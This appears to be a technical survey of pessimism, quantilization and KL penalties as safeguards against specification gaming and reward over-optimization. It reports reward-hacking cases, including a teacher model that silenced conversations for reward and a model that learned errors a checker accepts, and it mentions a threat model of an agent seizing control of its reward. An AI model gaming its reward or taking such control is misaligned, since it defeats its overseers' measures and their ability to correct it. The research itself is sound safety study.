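Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into a measured reward and an unmeasured part to work out when quantilization gives the best guarantee. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the demonstrators' actions, ranked by measured reward. If the unmeasured part can only lower performance, and lowers the demonstrators' by at most k on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average measured reward minus k/q. With normally distributed scores and k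 equal to 0.01 standard deviations, this guarantee is 1.65 standard deviations above the human average reward at q = 10%, 1.93 above at 3% and 1.67 above at 1%. At 0.1% it is 6.6 below, so selecting too hard makes the guaranteed result worse. If the unmeasured part can also raise performance without limit, quantilization no longer gives the best guarantee, and imitation or plain maximization may be safer.

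Carey also tested the method on three games with human demonstrations and misleading rewards. In one, the learner had to make a simulated robot hop forward, but the reward measured only how far the robot leaned forward. An ordinary reinforcement learner made the robot lean and fall over. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 1%. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was a pinball game for which the theory provides a guarantee, but the networks only approximated the distribution the guarantee assumes.

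The bound also covers only one choice at a time. Over 10,000 independent choices, people who cause a disaster once in a million actions have about a 1% chance of causing at least one. For a quantilizer with q = 1%, the chance could be as high as 63%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that their safety depends heavily on which distribution is trusted.

### What if the demonstrators do harm?

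These guarantees can only preserve whatever safety the human data have, and human drivers crash and doctors make harmful mistakes. If people cause a disaster once in 1,000 actions, the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1% is one in ten. If they cause it once in 100, the bound is 100%, which is no protection. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only events that have never happened, so it offers no protection against a kind of crash that has already occurred. If the log contains crashes, a learner can crash without leaving the data support.

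Li and colleagues warn that pessimistic learners can also pick up social biases, such as racial or gender bias, from their data, and that changing the reward may not easily correct these biases. More generally, if the data are biased against what the designers want, pessimism can lead to the wrong behavior even with the right reward.

A learner can still be safer than its demonstrators if someone removes the harmful parts of the data. The hopper, for example, learned to stay up from a policy that often fell. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will also do so with high probability, whatever its reward.

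They tested this on 16 datasets of simulated robots and cars, in which each step was labeled with a penalty for any unsafe behavior. They deleted every step with a penalty and trained ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. One of these learners, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit on nine of the datasets, while the best specialized method for each dataset did so on seven. But on the four datasets where the task was to move in a circle, ATAC's penalties were about three to six times the limit. The specialized methods also exceeded the limit on three of those four.

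Labeling harm can help even if no data is deleted. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a learner to earn reward while keeping the labeled costs below a limit. In a small simulated problem, the learner found better policies that met the limit even when the behavior policy did not. Both deleting data and limiting labeled costs require someone to recognize the harm and mark it in the data. If nobody noticed that a common medical treatment was harmful, the harm would have no label, and a pessimistic learner could count the treatment as safe because doctors used it so often.

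## When does staying close to a model of human behavior fail to protect?

The guarantees for quantilizers and for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent are based on the actual behavior of trustworthy people. A language model trained with a KL penalty stays close to a reference model, which only predicts what people would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference can remove the protection. A careful predictor assigns some probability to acts that people would never perform, and a policy trained for reward can make those acts common.

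### What a predictor can't rule out

Suppose the traffic lights worked on every trip in the commuters' log. A program that predicts the drivers' behavior assigns odds to two hypotheses about what they do in a power cut. In the first, they slow down at every junction, and in the second, they go straight through at full speed. Both fit the logged trips equally well, so the log can't change the odds between them. If the program starts with odds of a million to one against the second, the odds will be the same after a billion such trips.

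When the power fails, the program gives full speed a probability of about one in a million. If real drivers would never go at full speed then, a policy that does has an infinite KL divergence from the drivers. But its divergence from the program's predictions is only about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At 0.01 per nat, the penalty is 0.14.

The policy also incurs this penalty only once. After it has gone through one junction at full speed, only the reckless hypothesis still fits, so the program predicts full speed at the next junction too, and each later junction adds almost no penalty.

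KL divergence allows this because it doesn't behave like ordinary distance. The drivers' divergence from the program's predictions is about a millionth of a nat, and a policy that copies the predictions exactly has a divergence of zero from them. But that policy's divergence from the drivers is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

An imitator that copies the predictions is still nearly harmless, since it drives recklessly in only one power cut in a million. Cohen and Hutter reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity (*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, 2025). The problem arises when an optimizer makes the reckless driving common.

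### The 2024 theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized predictor called *Solomonoff induction*. It assigns every computer program that could be generating the data an initial weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations start with more weight.

The theorem concerns the moment when some event happens for the first time. From then on, there is a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward, as judged by the predictor's own model of the world, and whose total KL divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed limit. This holds however safely the people in the data behaved. The limit depends on

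Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ),

where K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The terms are:

- *d*, a constant for the code that searches through policies and updates probabilities. It doesn't depend on the event, on when the event happens or on how far ahead the policy plans.
- *K(U)*, the complexity of the goal. It is small if the goal is just to add up rewards.
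- *K(E)*, the complexity of recognizing the new event.
- *K(v · ξ)*, the complexity of a number that tells the search when to stop. It is the reward the policy aims for, v, times the probability that the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far, ξ. This term is the hardest to interpret, but a suitable choice of v can make it smaller.

The proof gives every program a twin. The twin behaves exactly like the original until the event happens, and then it maximizes reward. These extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Until the event, the two make identical predictions, so no data can separate them. When the event happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. A policy that acts as they predict therefore has a divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats. (The published bound divides by ln 2 instead,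 which gives a higher limit that is also true.)

If Δ is 100 bits, for example, the limit is 69 nats for the policy's entire future, or 0.007 nats per step over 10,000 steps. A policy can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs and use its allowed divergence then.

Nobody knows how large Δ would be for a realistic task. If it were 5,000 bits, the limit would be about 3,500 nats, and a total budget of 50 nats might still prevent the switch. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a tight enough budget would protect. That budget would have to cover the whole time the system acts, but developers often set the penalty per token and let the total grow.

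The result is alarming only if achieving near-maximal reward is bad, and Cohen and colleagues assume that it is. They have in mind an agent that could permanently secure its reward by taking control of it from people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) support part of this assumption in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by giving conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal provably causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behavior would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

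### Why more data barely helps

More data does not necessarily make a larger KL budget safe, even though it makes the predictor better at predicting people in familiar situations. The amount of data affects the bound only through K(E), which grows over time because the simplest events have already happened and the remaining ones take longer to describe.

This effect is extremely weak. One kind of new event is the arrival of a particular time step, and even a distant step can have a number that is easy to describe. Step 1,000,000,000 is still to come after a million steps, and once it has passed, step 10^100 takes hardly any more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually falls below the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

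However, the next simple event may be a long way off, and an agent that stops running before then can't use it. How often such events happen is an empirical question. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A different measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. *Total variation distance*, for example, measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Under a limit of 0.1, a policy can assign 10% probability to an act that people never perform. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy limited this way raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people. A KL limit around a perfect copy would rule out anything that people never do, so the KL limit's weakness comes from using an imperfect copy.

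Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run. Researchers regularly use it to explain deep learning, as Sterkenburg (2026) notes, but this doesn't show that real networks share the flaw. Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and argue that a problem with it should worry us more as real predictors become more careful.

### The teacher that fell silent

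To see whether a real predictor has a similar weakness, they trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral 8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference model. A second program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it either became too weak to matter once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy or kept the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built the network so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

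The teachers learned to say nothing because many empty replies from the student earned more in total than a few cheerful ones. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and each conversation was limited to 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher could make both sides fall silent, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time.

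As in the power cut, most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the reference model predicted more of them. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. A low divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a long conversation is normal.

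GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the transcript from the less heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimized one is "better" | Less optimized one is "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Reference model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

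If one real teacher in 22,000 behaved this way, a teacher who always did so would diverge from real teachers by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 would keep answering lines like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the 10-nat teacher was probably more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that predicts them. This is a judgment about the training data, which they did not measure.

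The experiment supports the parts of the argument about the predictor and the optimizer. The predictor assigned enough probability to a simple, unusual behavior that the optimizer could amplify it while staying close to the predictor. But the theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple because they are optimal, since "maximize the reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for other reasons, so the experiment did not test this step. It also didn't involve a policy that waits for an unprecedented event, and the resulting teacher was rude, not dangerous. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

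### Using the lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a solution, which is to make the predictor pessimistic about what people would do. The predictor keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

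Suppose three models are still plausible when the power fails.

| Action at the junction | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Stop | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The imitator slows down with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.2. An ordinary predictor would average the models and give full speed some probability. The imitator instead rules out any action that at least one plausible model gives zero probability.

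We can now prove that staying close to this predictor also means staying close to the real demonstrator. Write ν(a) for the lowest probability of action a, and μ(a) for its probability under the true model of the demonstrator. If the true model is in the set, the lowest probability can't be higher than the true one, so ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action. For any policy π, it follows that

D(π ‖ ν) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/ν(a)] ≥ Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/μ(a)] = D(π ‖ μ),

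because a smaller denominator makes each logarithm larger. A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic predictor is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The same argument works for whole sequences of actions. If the demonstrator would never do something, a policy with a finite budget can't do it either.

The proof requires the true model to stay in the set. To build the set, the imitator ranks the models by their current probability. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is its initial probability. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models in the set, which leads to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

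In a toy example from the 2021 paper, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It chose among about half a million models of the human agent, one of them correct. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client ever quit. The theory gives a much weaker guarantee about how much help an imitator might need. In this example, its bound on the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is around 10^50.

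### What the safer predictor costs

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic predictor at a useful scale. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, but the networks could all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. The guarantee also assumes that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic for people.

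The optimizer also sometimes has to stop and ask. In the example above, even the policy closest to the predictor would use 0.22 nats of the budget at that junction if it never asked there. If the models disagree completely, no policy that always acts can stay within any finite budget.

Cohen and colleagues also accept a limit on performance, writing that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance", only one to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". A budget of 10 nats would allow a policy to do reliably what people do once in 22,000 attempts, whether that is a success or a disaster. The strongest protection covers only what people never do, and it blocks good acts as well as bad ones, as with the agent that asks its mentor.

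In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. We can recognize a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it look nothing like human behavior. Another reader replied that reward has limits too, since we can't always extend our past judgments to new situations.

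### Too much optimization of an imperfect reward

The teacher's case is an example of *over-optimization*, in which a policy's measured reward keeps rising while its true performance falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how over-optimization depends on KL divergence. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimized GPT-3-type language models against the smaller ones.

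The true reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, it approximately followed

- d · (a − b · d) when the program drew many answers and kept the one with the highest score, and
- d · (a − b · ln d) under reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the first formula peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25. The second formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

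A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At any given divergence, penalized and unpenalized models had about the same true reward, so the penalty acted like stopping training early, which helps only if the developer stops at the right point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far it is worth going depends on how much the reward model has learned from human preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the average true reward can rise by at most

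σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit, but it still gives the policy more room to exploit errors. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful budget only from 9.9 to 14.5 nats, and the highest possible gain by about a fifth. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. A 70-billion-parameter model again stood in for people.

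### Rare errors of enormous size

These results apply to rewards whose errors are mostly moderate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail much more completely if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the chance that a reference model's answer is overrated by more than t points is 1/t². A policy can add at least 10 points to its average reward by giving such answers with probability 10/t.

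| Size of error, t | How often the reference does this | How often the policy does this | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

The policy has to change less when the errors it exploits are larger. In the last row, it answers as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its answers are hardly any better, but its measured reward has risen by at least 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that the measured reward can grow without limit while the policy's divergence from the reference model approaches zero and its true performance gets no better than that model's.

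This can't happen when the errors have light tails. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true quality.

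Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. If a policy put the best such text in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03, so the KL penalty would outweigh the gain. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the policies in the proof. But future rewards could have heavier tails, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason that current training works. Developers can prevent this particular failure by capping the reward, and some also try to make the reward model pessimistic, as in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025).

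### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one caps the reward, but it can still grade answers incorrectly. For example, code can pass every available test and fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones.

A KL penalty limits how much such errors can spread. In idealized training that starts at the reference model and takes very small steps, the divergence from the reference model never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of the reference model's answers that are accepted and β is the penalty per nat. The probability of an accepted error can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence.

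Suppose the reference model gives correct answers 30% of the time, accepted errors 30% and rejected answers 40%. With a penalty strength of β = 0.01, the divergence could reach 40 nats. The bound on how much the share of any type of answer can change is then above 100%, so it provides no protection. Keeping the change below ten percentage points would require a β of about 20, but a penalty that strong would also keep the share of correct answers from rising by more than ten points.

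The penalty therefore limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The ideal policy would preserve the human model's ratio of correct answers to accepted errors, since both earn a reward of 1, but actual training may not. The same network parameters produce all the answers, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can increase the probability of accepted errors by a larger factor.

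Moya and colleagues show that nothing recorded during training can reveal whether the model is learning correct answers or errors that the checker accepts. Two worlds could have the same accepted answers, but with the correct and wrong ones swapped. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically. Any adjustment that reduces errors in one world therefore reduces correct answers in the other. As with the open and closed bridges, no method can guarantee success in both worlds without further information. A penalty can still help on a particular task, for instance if the reference model rarely makes errors that the checker accepts.

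They demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had those two right but the earlier ones wrong. The model started with roughly the mixture of answers in the example above. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

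The researchers then repeated the training with audits that revealed whether accepted answers were correct. They used the results to make the errors less likely without slowing the rise in accepted answers. The model got 97.2% right when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% right when they audited a quarter of them.

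## Can the limit be raised without losing the protection?

The audits in the last example let the model improve without learning to cheat because they supplied information that the checker lacked. Other proposals for relaxing a learner's pessimism also need either new data or an assumption about what the existing data leave out.

### Caution that treats equivalent situations alike

Data can be uneven in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a roundabout works the same way from all four sides and the second exit is always best. If thousands of logged drivers entered from the north and only a few from the east, a penalty based on trip counts may rule out the second exit for drivers from the east.

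*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that when a policy has to handle new situations, how unevenly pessimism lowers the values of different actions matters more than how much it lowers them overall. Subtracting 1,000 from every action's value doesn't change which action has the highest value, but subtracting 0.1 from the best action's value alone can.

Two proven results apply to an infinitely wide neural network that learns to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. The first is that the network very probably acts optimally in new situations that the task's symmetry makes equivalent to the training ones, however far its values are below the true ones. This holds if the given values are the same in all equivalent training situations and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin. The second is that, in some problems, mildly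 pessimistic values that break the symmetry do worse than extremely pessimistic values that respect it.

The test used a simulated arm with two joints, whose hand must reach the center of a circle. The shoulder sits somewhere on the circle. The networks were trained with four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and then tested with others. The table shows average returns in the new positions over 50 training runs. A return of 1 is about the best possible.

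| Largest underestimate of a value | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The asymmetric network in the last row also did badly in the positions it had trained on, with a return of 0.51, so poor generalization explains only part of its low score.

A real offline learner has to estimate the values itself, often from lopsided data. Weltevrede and colleagues trained implicit Q-learning on mediocre data from a single shoulder position, and it scored 0.32 in new positions. Adding copies of the data rotated by 90 degrees raised the score to 0.61. Penalizing the policy for responding differently to a situation and its rotated copy raised it to 0.85.

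The theorems assume that the pessimistic values already rank the best action first in the training situations. Symmetry therefore helps a learner transfer a good action to situations where nobody took it, but not discover one that nobody took anywhere. The learner also has to know the symmetry in advance. If the eastern entrance has a bicycle crossing that the others lack, a learner that assumes symmetry will be wrongly confident there, and it can't detect the mistake from the northern data. The evidence so far comes from one toy task and two algorithms.

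### Planning for many possible worlds

A pessimistic learner optimizes its result in the worst plausible world, while a *Bayesian* learner assigns each plausible world a probability and maximizes its average result across them, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose again that the best recorded route scores 0.75 and that the untried route D scores either 1 or 0, with equal odds. Over 100 trips, a learner that stays on the recorded route earns 75. A Bayesian learner tries D on the first trip and then keeps whichever route is better. It earns 100 if D scores 1 and 74.25 if D scores 0, or about 87 on average. For a single trip, it would stay on the recorded route because D averages 0.5. Its advantage comes from learning while it acts, which the earlier proof about unavoidable losses did not allow.

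The Bayesian learner gives up the worst-case guarantee. If the first trip on D also carried a 1% chance of a 1,000-point loss, trying it would still be better by about two points on average. A pessimistic learner that considered the loss plausible would avoid D. The Bayesian learner's choice also depends on the odds it starts with, which can't be corrected from the log for a route that nobody took.

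*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) presents a practical version of this idea. The team trained 100 models of the environment on the same log, and their predictions tend to differ where data is thin. The policy then trained on simulated episodes, each generated by one randomly chosen model. It could remember earlier steps, so it could learn to infer which kind of environment it was in. The table compares this method's average scores with those of the best cautious method that also used a learned model.

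| Benchmark | Datasets | Bayesian method | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Simulated hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The Bayesian method had the highest average score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets, but it trailed overall on all four benchmarks. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behavior and on 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with medium quality and narrow coverage, which include recordings of people twirling a pen with the simulated hand. Human demonstrations often have narrow coverage, so this method may help least where people already perform well and in similar ways.

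Some caution also remained, because each imagined episode stopped when the models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the log. Ni and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for disagreement. On the first benchmark, a small penalty hardly changed the average score, and the largest lowered it from 80 to 57. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. They chose settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real task, as researchers in the field usually do, so someone who can't run such tests might get worse results.

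*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results with a method that also draws from a set of models, giving more weight to those that agree with the learner's current value estimates. The method averaged 91.2 on 18 datasets of simulated robots, compared with 88.2 for the best alternative and 73.7 for conservative Q-learning (CQL). It scored highest on 13 of them.

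The method is called "pessimism-free" because it subtracts nothing for uncertainty. But it still penalizes the policy's KL divergence from the behavior policy, and removing that penalty lowered scores by between 5% and 79%. The results suggest that a learner can do without an uncertainty penalty, but not that it can safely ignore the demonstrators' behavior. The method also consistently predicted higher returns than it achieved, so users can't treat its predictions as a minimum, as they could with a valid lower bound.

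### Moving the caution into the reward

A developer can also make the reward pessimistic and leave the policy unconstrained. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* starts with an ordinary reward model, trained on preferences between pairs of summaries. A language model generates 64 summaries of a text, and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Further training lowers that summary's score relative to one from the reference model, while still training the reward model to predict the recorded preferences. A summary that scored well only because of an error in the reward model should lose its advantage, while one that resembles the preferred summaries can keep it.

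The table shows how often the trained models' summaries beat human-written ones, with each model's KL divergence from the reference in nats.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to terrible summaries, while the pessimistic reward did not. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the score by almost five points, which suggests that using both made the learner too cautious. But the pessimistic reward alone scored only 0.6 points higher than the usual ordinary reward with a penalty, so these results are stronger evidence that the penalty can be replaced than that replacing it helps.

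The test was small, with trained models of about a billion parameters and a single language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, as the judge instead of people. None of the four policies won half of the comparisons, so by this measure none matched the human writers. In a second test, where models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the new method scored 98.3 and the best alternative 95.0. One language model both supplied the training preferences and scored the results, so this test didn't involve human preferences.

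A theorem shows that, if the true reward is among those the reward model can represent, the method's policy does nearly as well as any other policy that picks the best of several samples and is covered by the preference data. This guarantee protects against overestimated answers but does not limit how unusual the policy's behavior may become. A divergence of 14 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million act routine, so at 114 nats closeness to the reference offers no practical protection.

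The reward model was also trained against much weaker optimization than was later applied to it. Picking the best of 64 samples produces a policy whose KL divergence from the model that wrote them is at most ln(64) − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats. Training could have left in place errors that only a stronger search would find.

### What happens when the reference model moves

In an earlier example, a policy moved far from its original reference because each round of training used the last round's policy as its new reference. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the combined effect of such resets. If π₀ is the original model, r the reward and β the price per nat, then perfect training in each round gives

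- after one round, π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)
- after two rounds, π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)
- after k rounds, πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp(kr/β) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/k) ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each line must still be divided by a constant. The last line is the best policy for a single round with a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.2 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.02.

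The protection weakens in the same way. In the earlier example, three rounds at β = 0.2 raised a success rate of one in 10,000 to more than 99%. They would do the same for a wrong answer if it were the only one the checker accepted. Each round still has its own penalty, but together the rounds remove the limit that the original reference imposed.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the same equivalence, then finds that real training doesn't follow it exactly. Its experiments trained models to summarize posts and treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. The table shows how often a trained model's summary scored higher than the reference summary.

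| Model | Fixed reference | Reference with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smallest Pythia model, no fixed penalty the researchers tried did as well as resets. They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run with a fixed penalty of 0.06, which should be equivalent after five rounds. The measured rewards were similar at that point, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Their explanation is that long training within each round moves the policy toward regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward, and that the reward model was more accurate there.

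This advantage did not carry over to a second task, in which models followed general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge. Resets raised the win rate by 0.5 points for the smallest of three models and lowered it by 0.5 and 3.6 points for the other two.

Resetting the reference policy can also stop training from stalling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes unusually long training of reasoning models, reports that the KL term increasingly dominates the objective, so the policy changes less and less. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy lets the policy keep improving.

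*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why many strongly penalized rounds may work better than one weakly penalized round. In its example problem, the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but ordinary policy-gradient training with a fixed reference first shifts probability toward answers that are merely good. The average reward keeps rising, but the best answer becomes so rare that training needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-perfect final policy is too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare during training.

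With resets, each round can use a strong penalty. If every round is solved exactly, the shortfall from the highest possible reward after k rounds is at most

β · ln(C) / k,

where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best answer. With C = 6 and β = 1, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. Small errors in each round don't spoil the result, and for most questions the policy keeps giving best answers at least half as often as the original model did. Huang and colleagues prove that practical algorithms can achieve this for a simplified model in which training adjusts only weights on fixed features.

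The "best" answer in this theory is the one with the highest measured reward, so resets preserve any wrong answers the checker accepts just as well as correct ones.

A developer can instead keep the original anchor and add a moving one. Chatterjee gives a formula for the best policy under both penalties. Let β be the price of leaving the original behavior policy and κ the price of leaving the previous round's policy. For a reward of 1 or 0, the total increase in the log-odds of success follows

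new increase = (κ · previous increase + 1) / (β + κ).

With β = κ = 0.2, the increase is 2.5 after one round, 3.75 after two and 4.375 after three, and it approaches 1/β = 5, which a single round with only the original penalty would reach. The moving anchor slows the policy's approach to the original limit but does not raise that limit, so this design keeps the original protection. Chatterjee tested the method on only one real dataset, 3,030 recorded steps of balancing a pole on a cart.

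### Practicing after offline training

A learner can find out whether an untried action works only if somebody tries it. In *offline-to-online* training, the learner first trains on a fixed log and then practices in the real task. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies this approach by stating that dataset quality sets an upper bound on offline performance. That is true if quality means coverage of good actions, but not if it means the average demonstrator's score.

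New trips reduce an uncertainty penalty quickly. In the earlier log of 1,000 trips, a cautious learner chose route B because route C had only five trips. If drivers made 12 more trips on C and its average stayed at 0.95, its lower bound would rise from 0.34 to 0.62, just above B's 0.61, and the learner would switch to C. Route D would need 17 trips averaging 0.95.

A KL penalty would shrink much less. Even if the developer recalculated the behavior policy from the larger log, the penalty for always taking C would fall only from 5.3 nats to 4.1, because C would make up just 1.7% of the trips.

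A learner that stays fully pessimistic won't choose C until the data exist, so a supervisor must order the trial trips, a mentor must step in when asked, or the learner must become less cautious.

Performance often drops when a learner trained offline begins to practice, and pessimism can be the cause. Suppose the learner's usual road is worth 0.75, but offline training has pushed its estimate of that road down to 0.2. The learner tries a new road and finds that it is worth 0.4. Because 0.4 is higher than 0.2, the learner switches to the worse road and stays there until it corrects its estimate of the old one.

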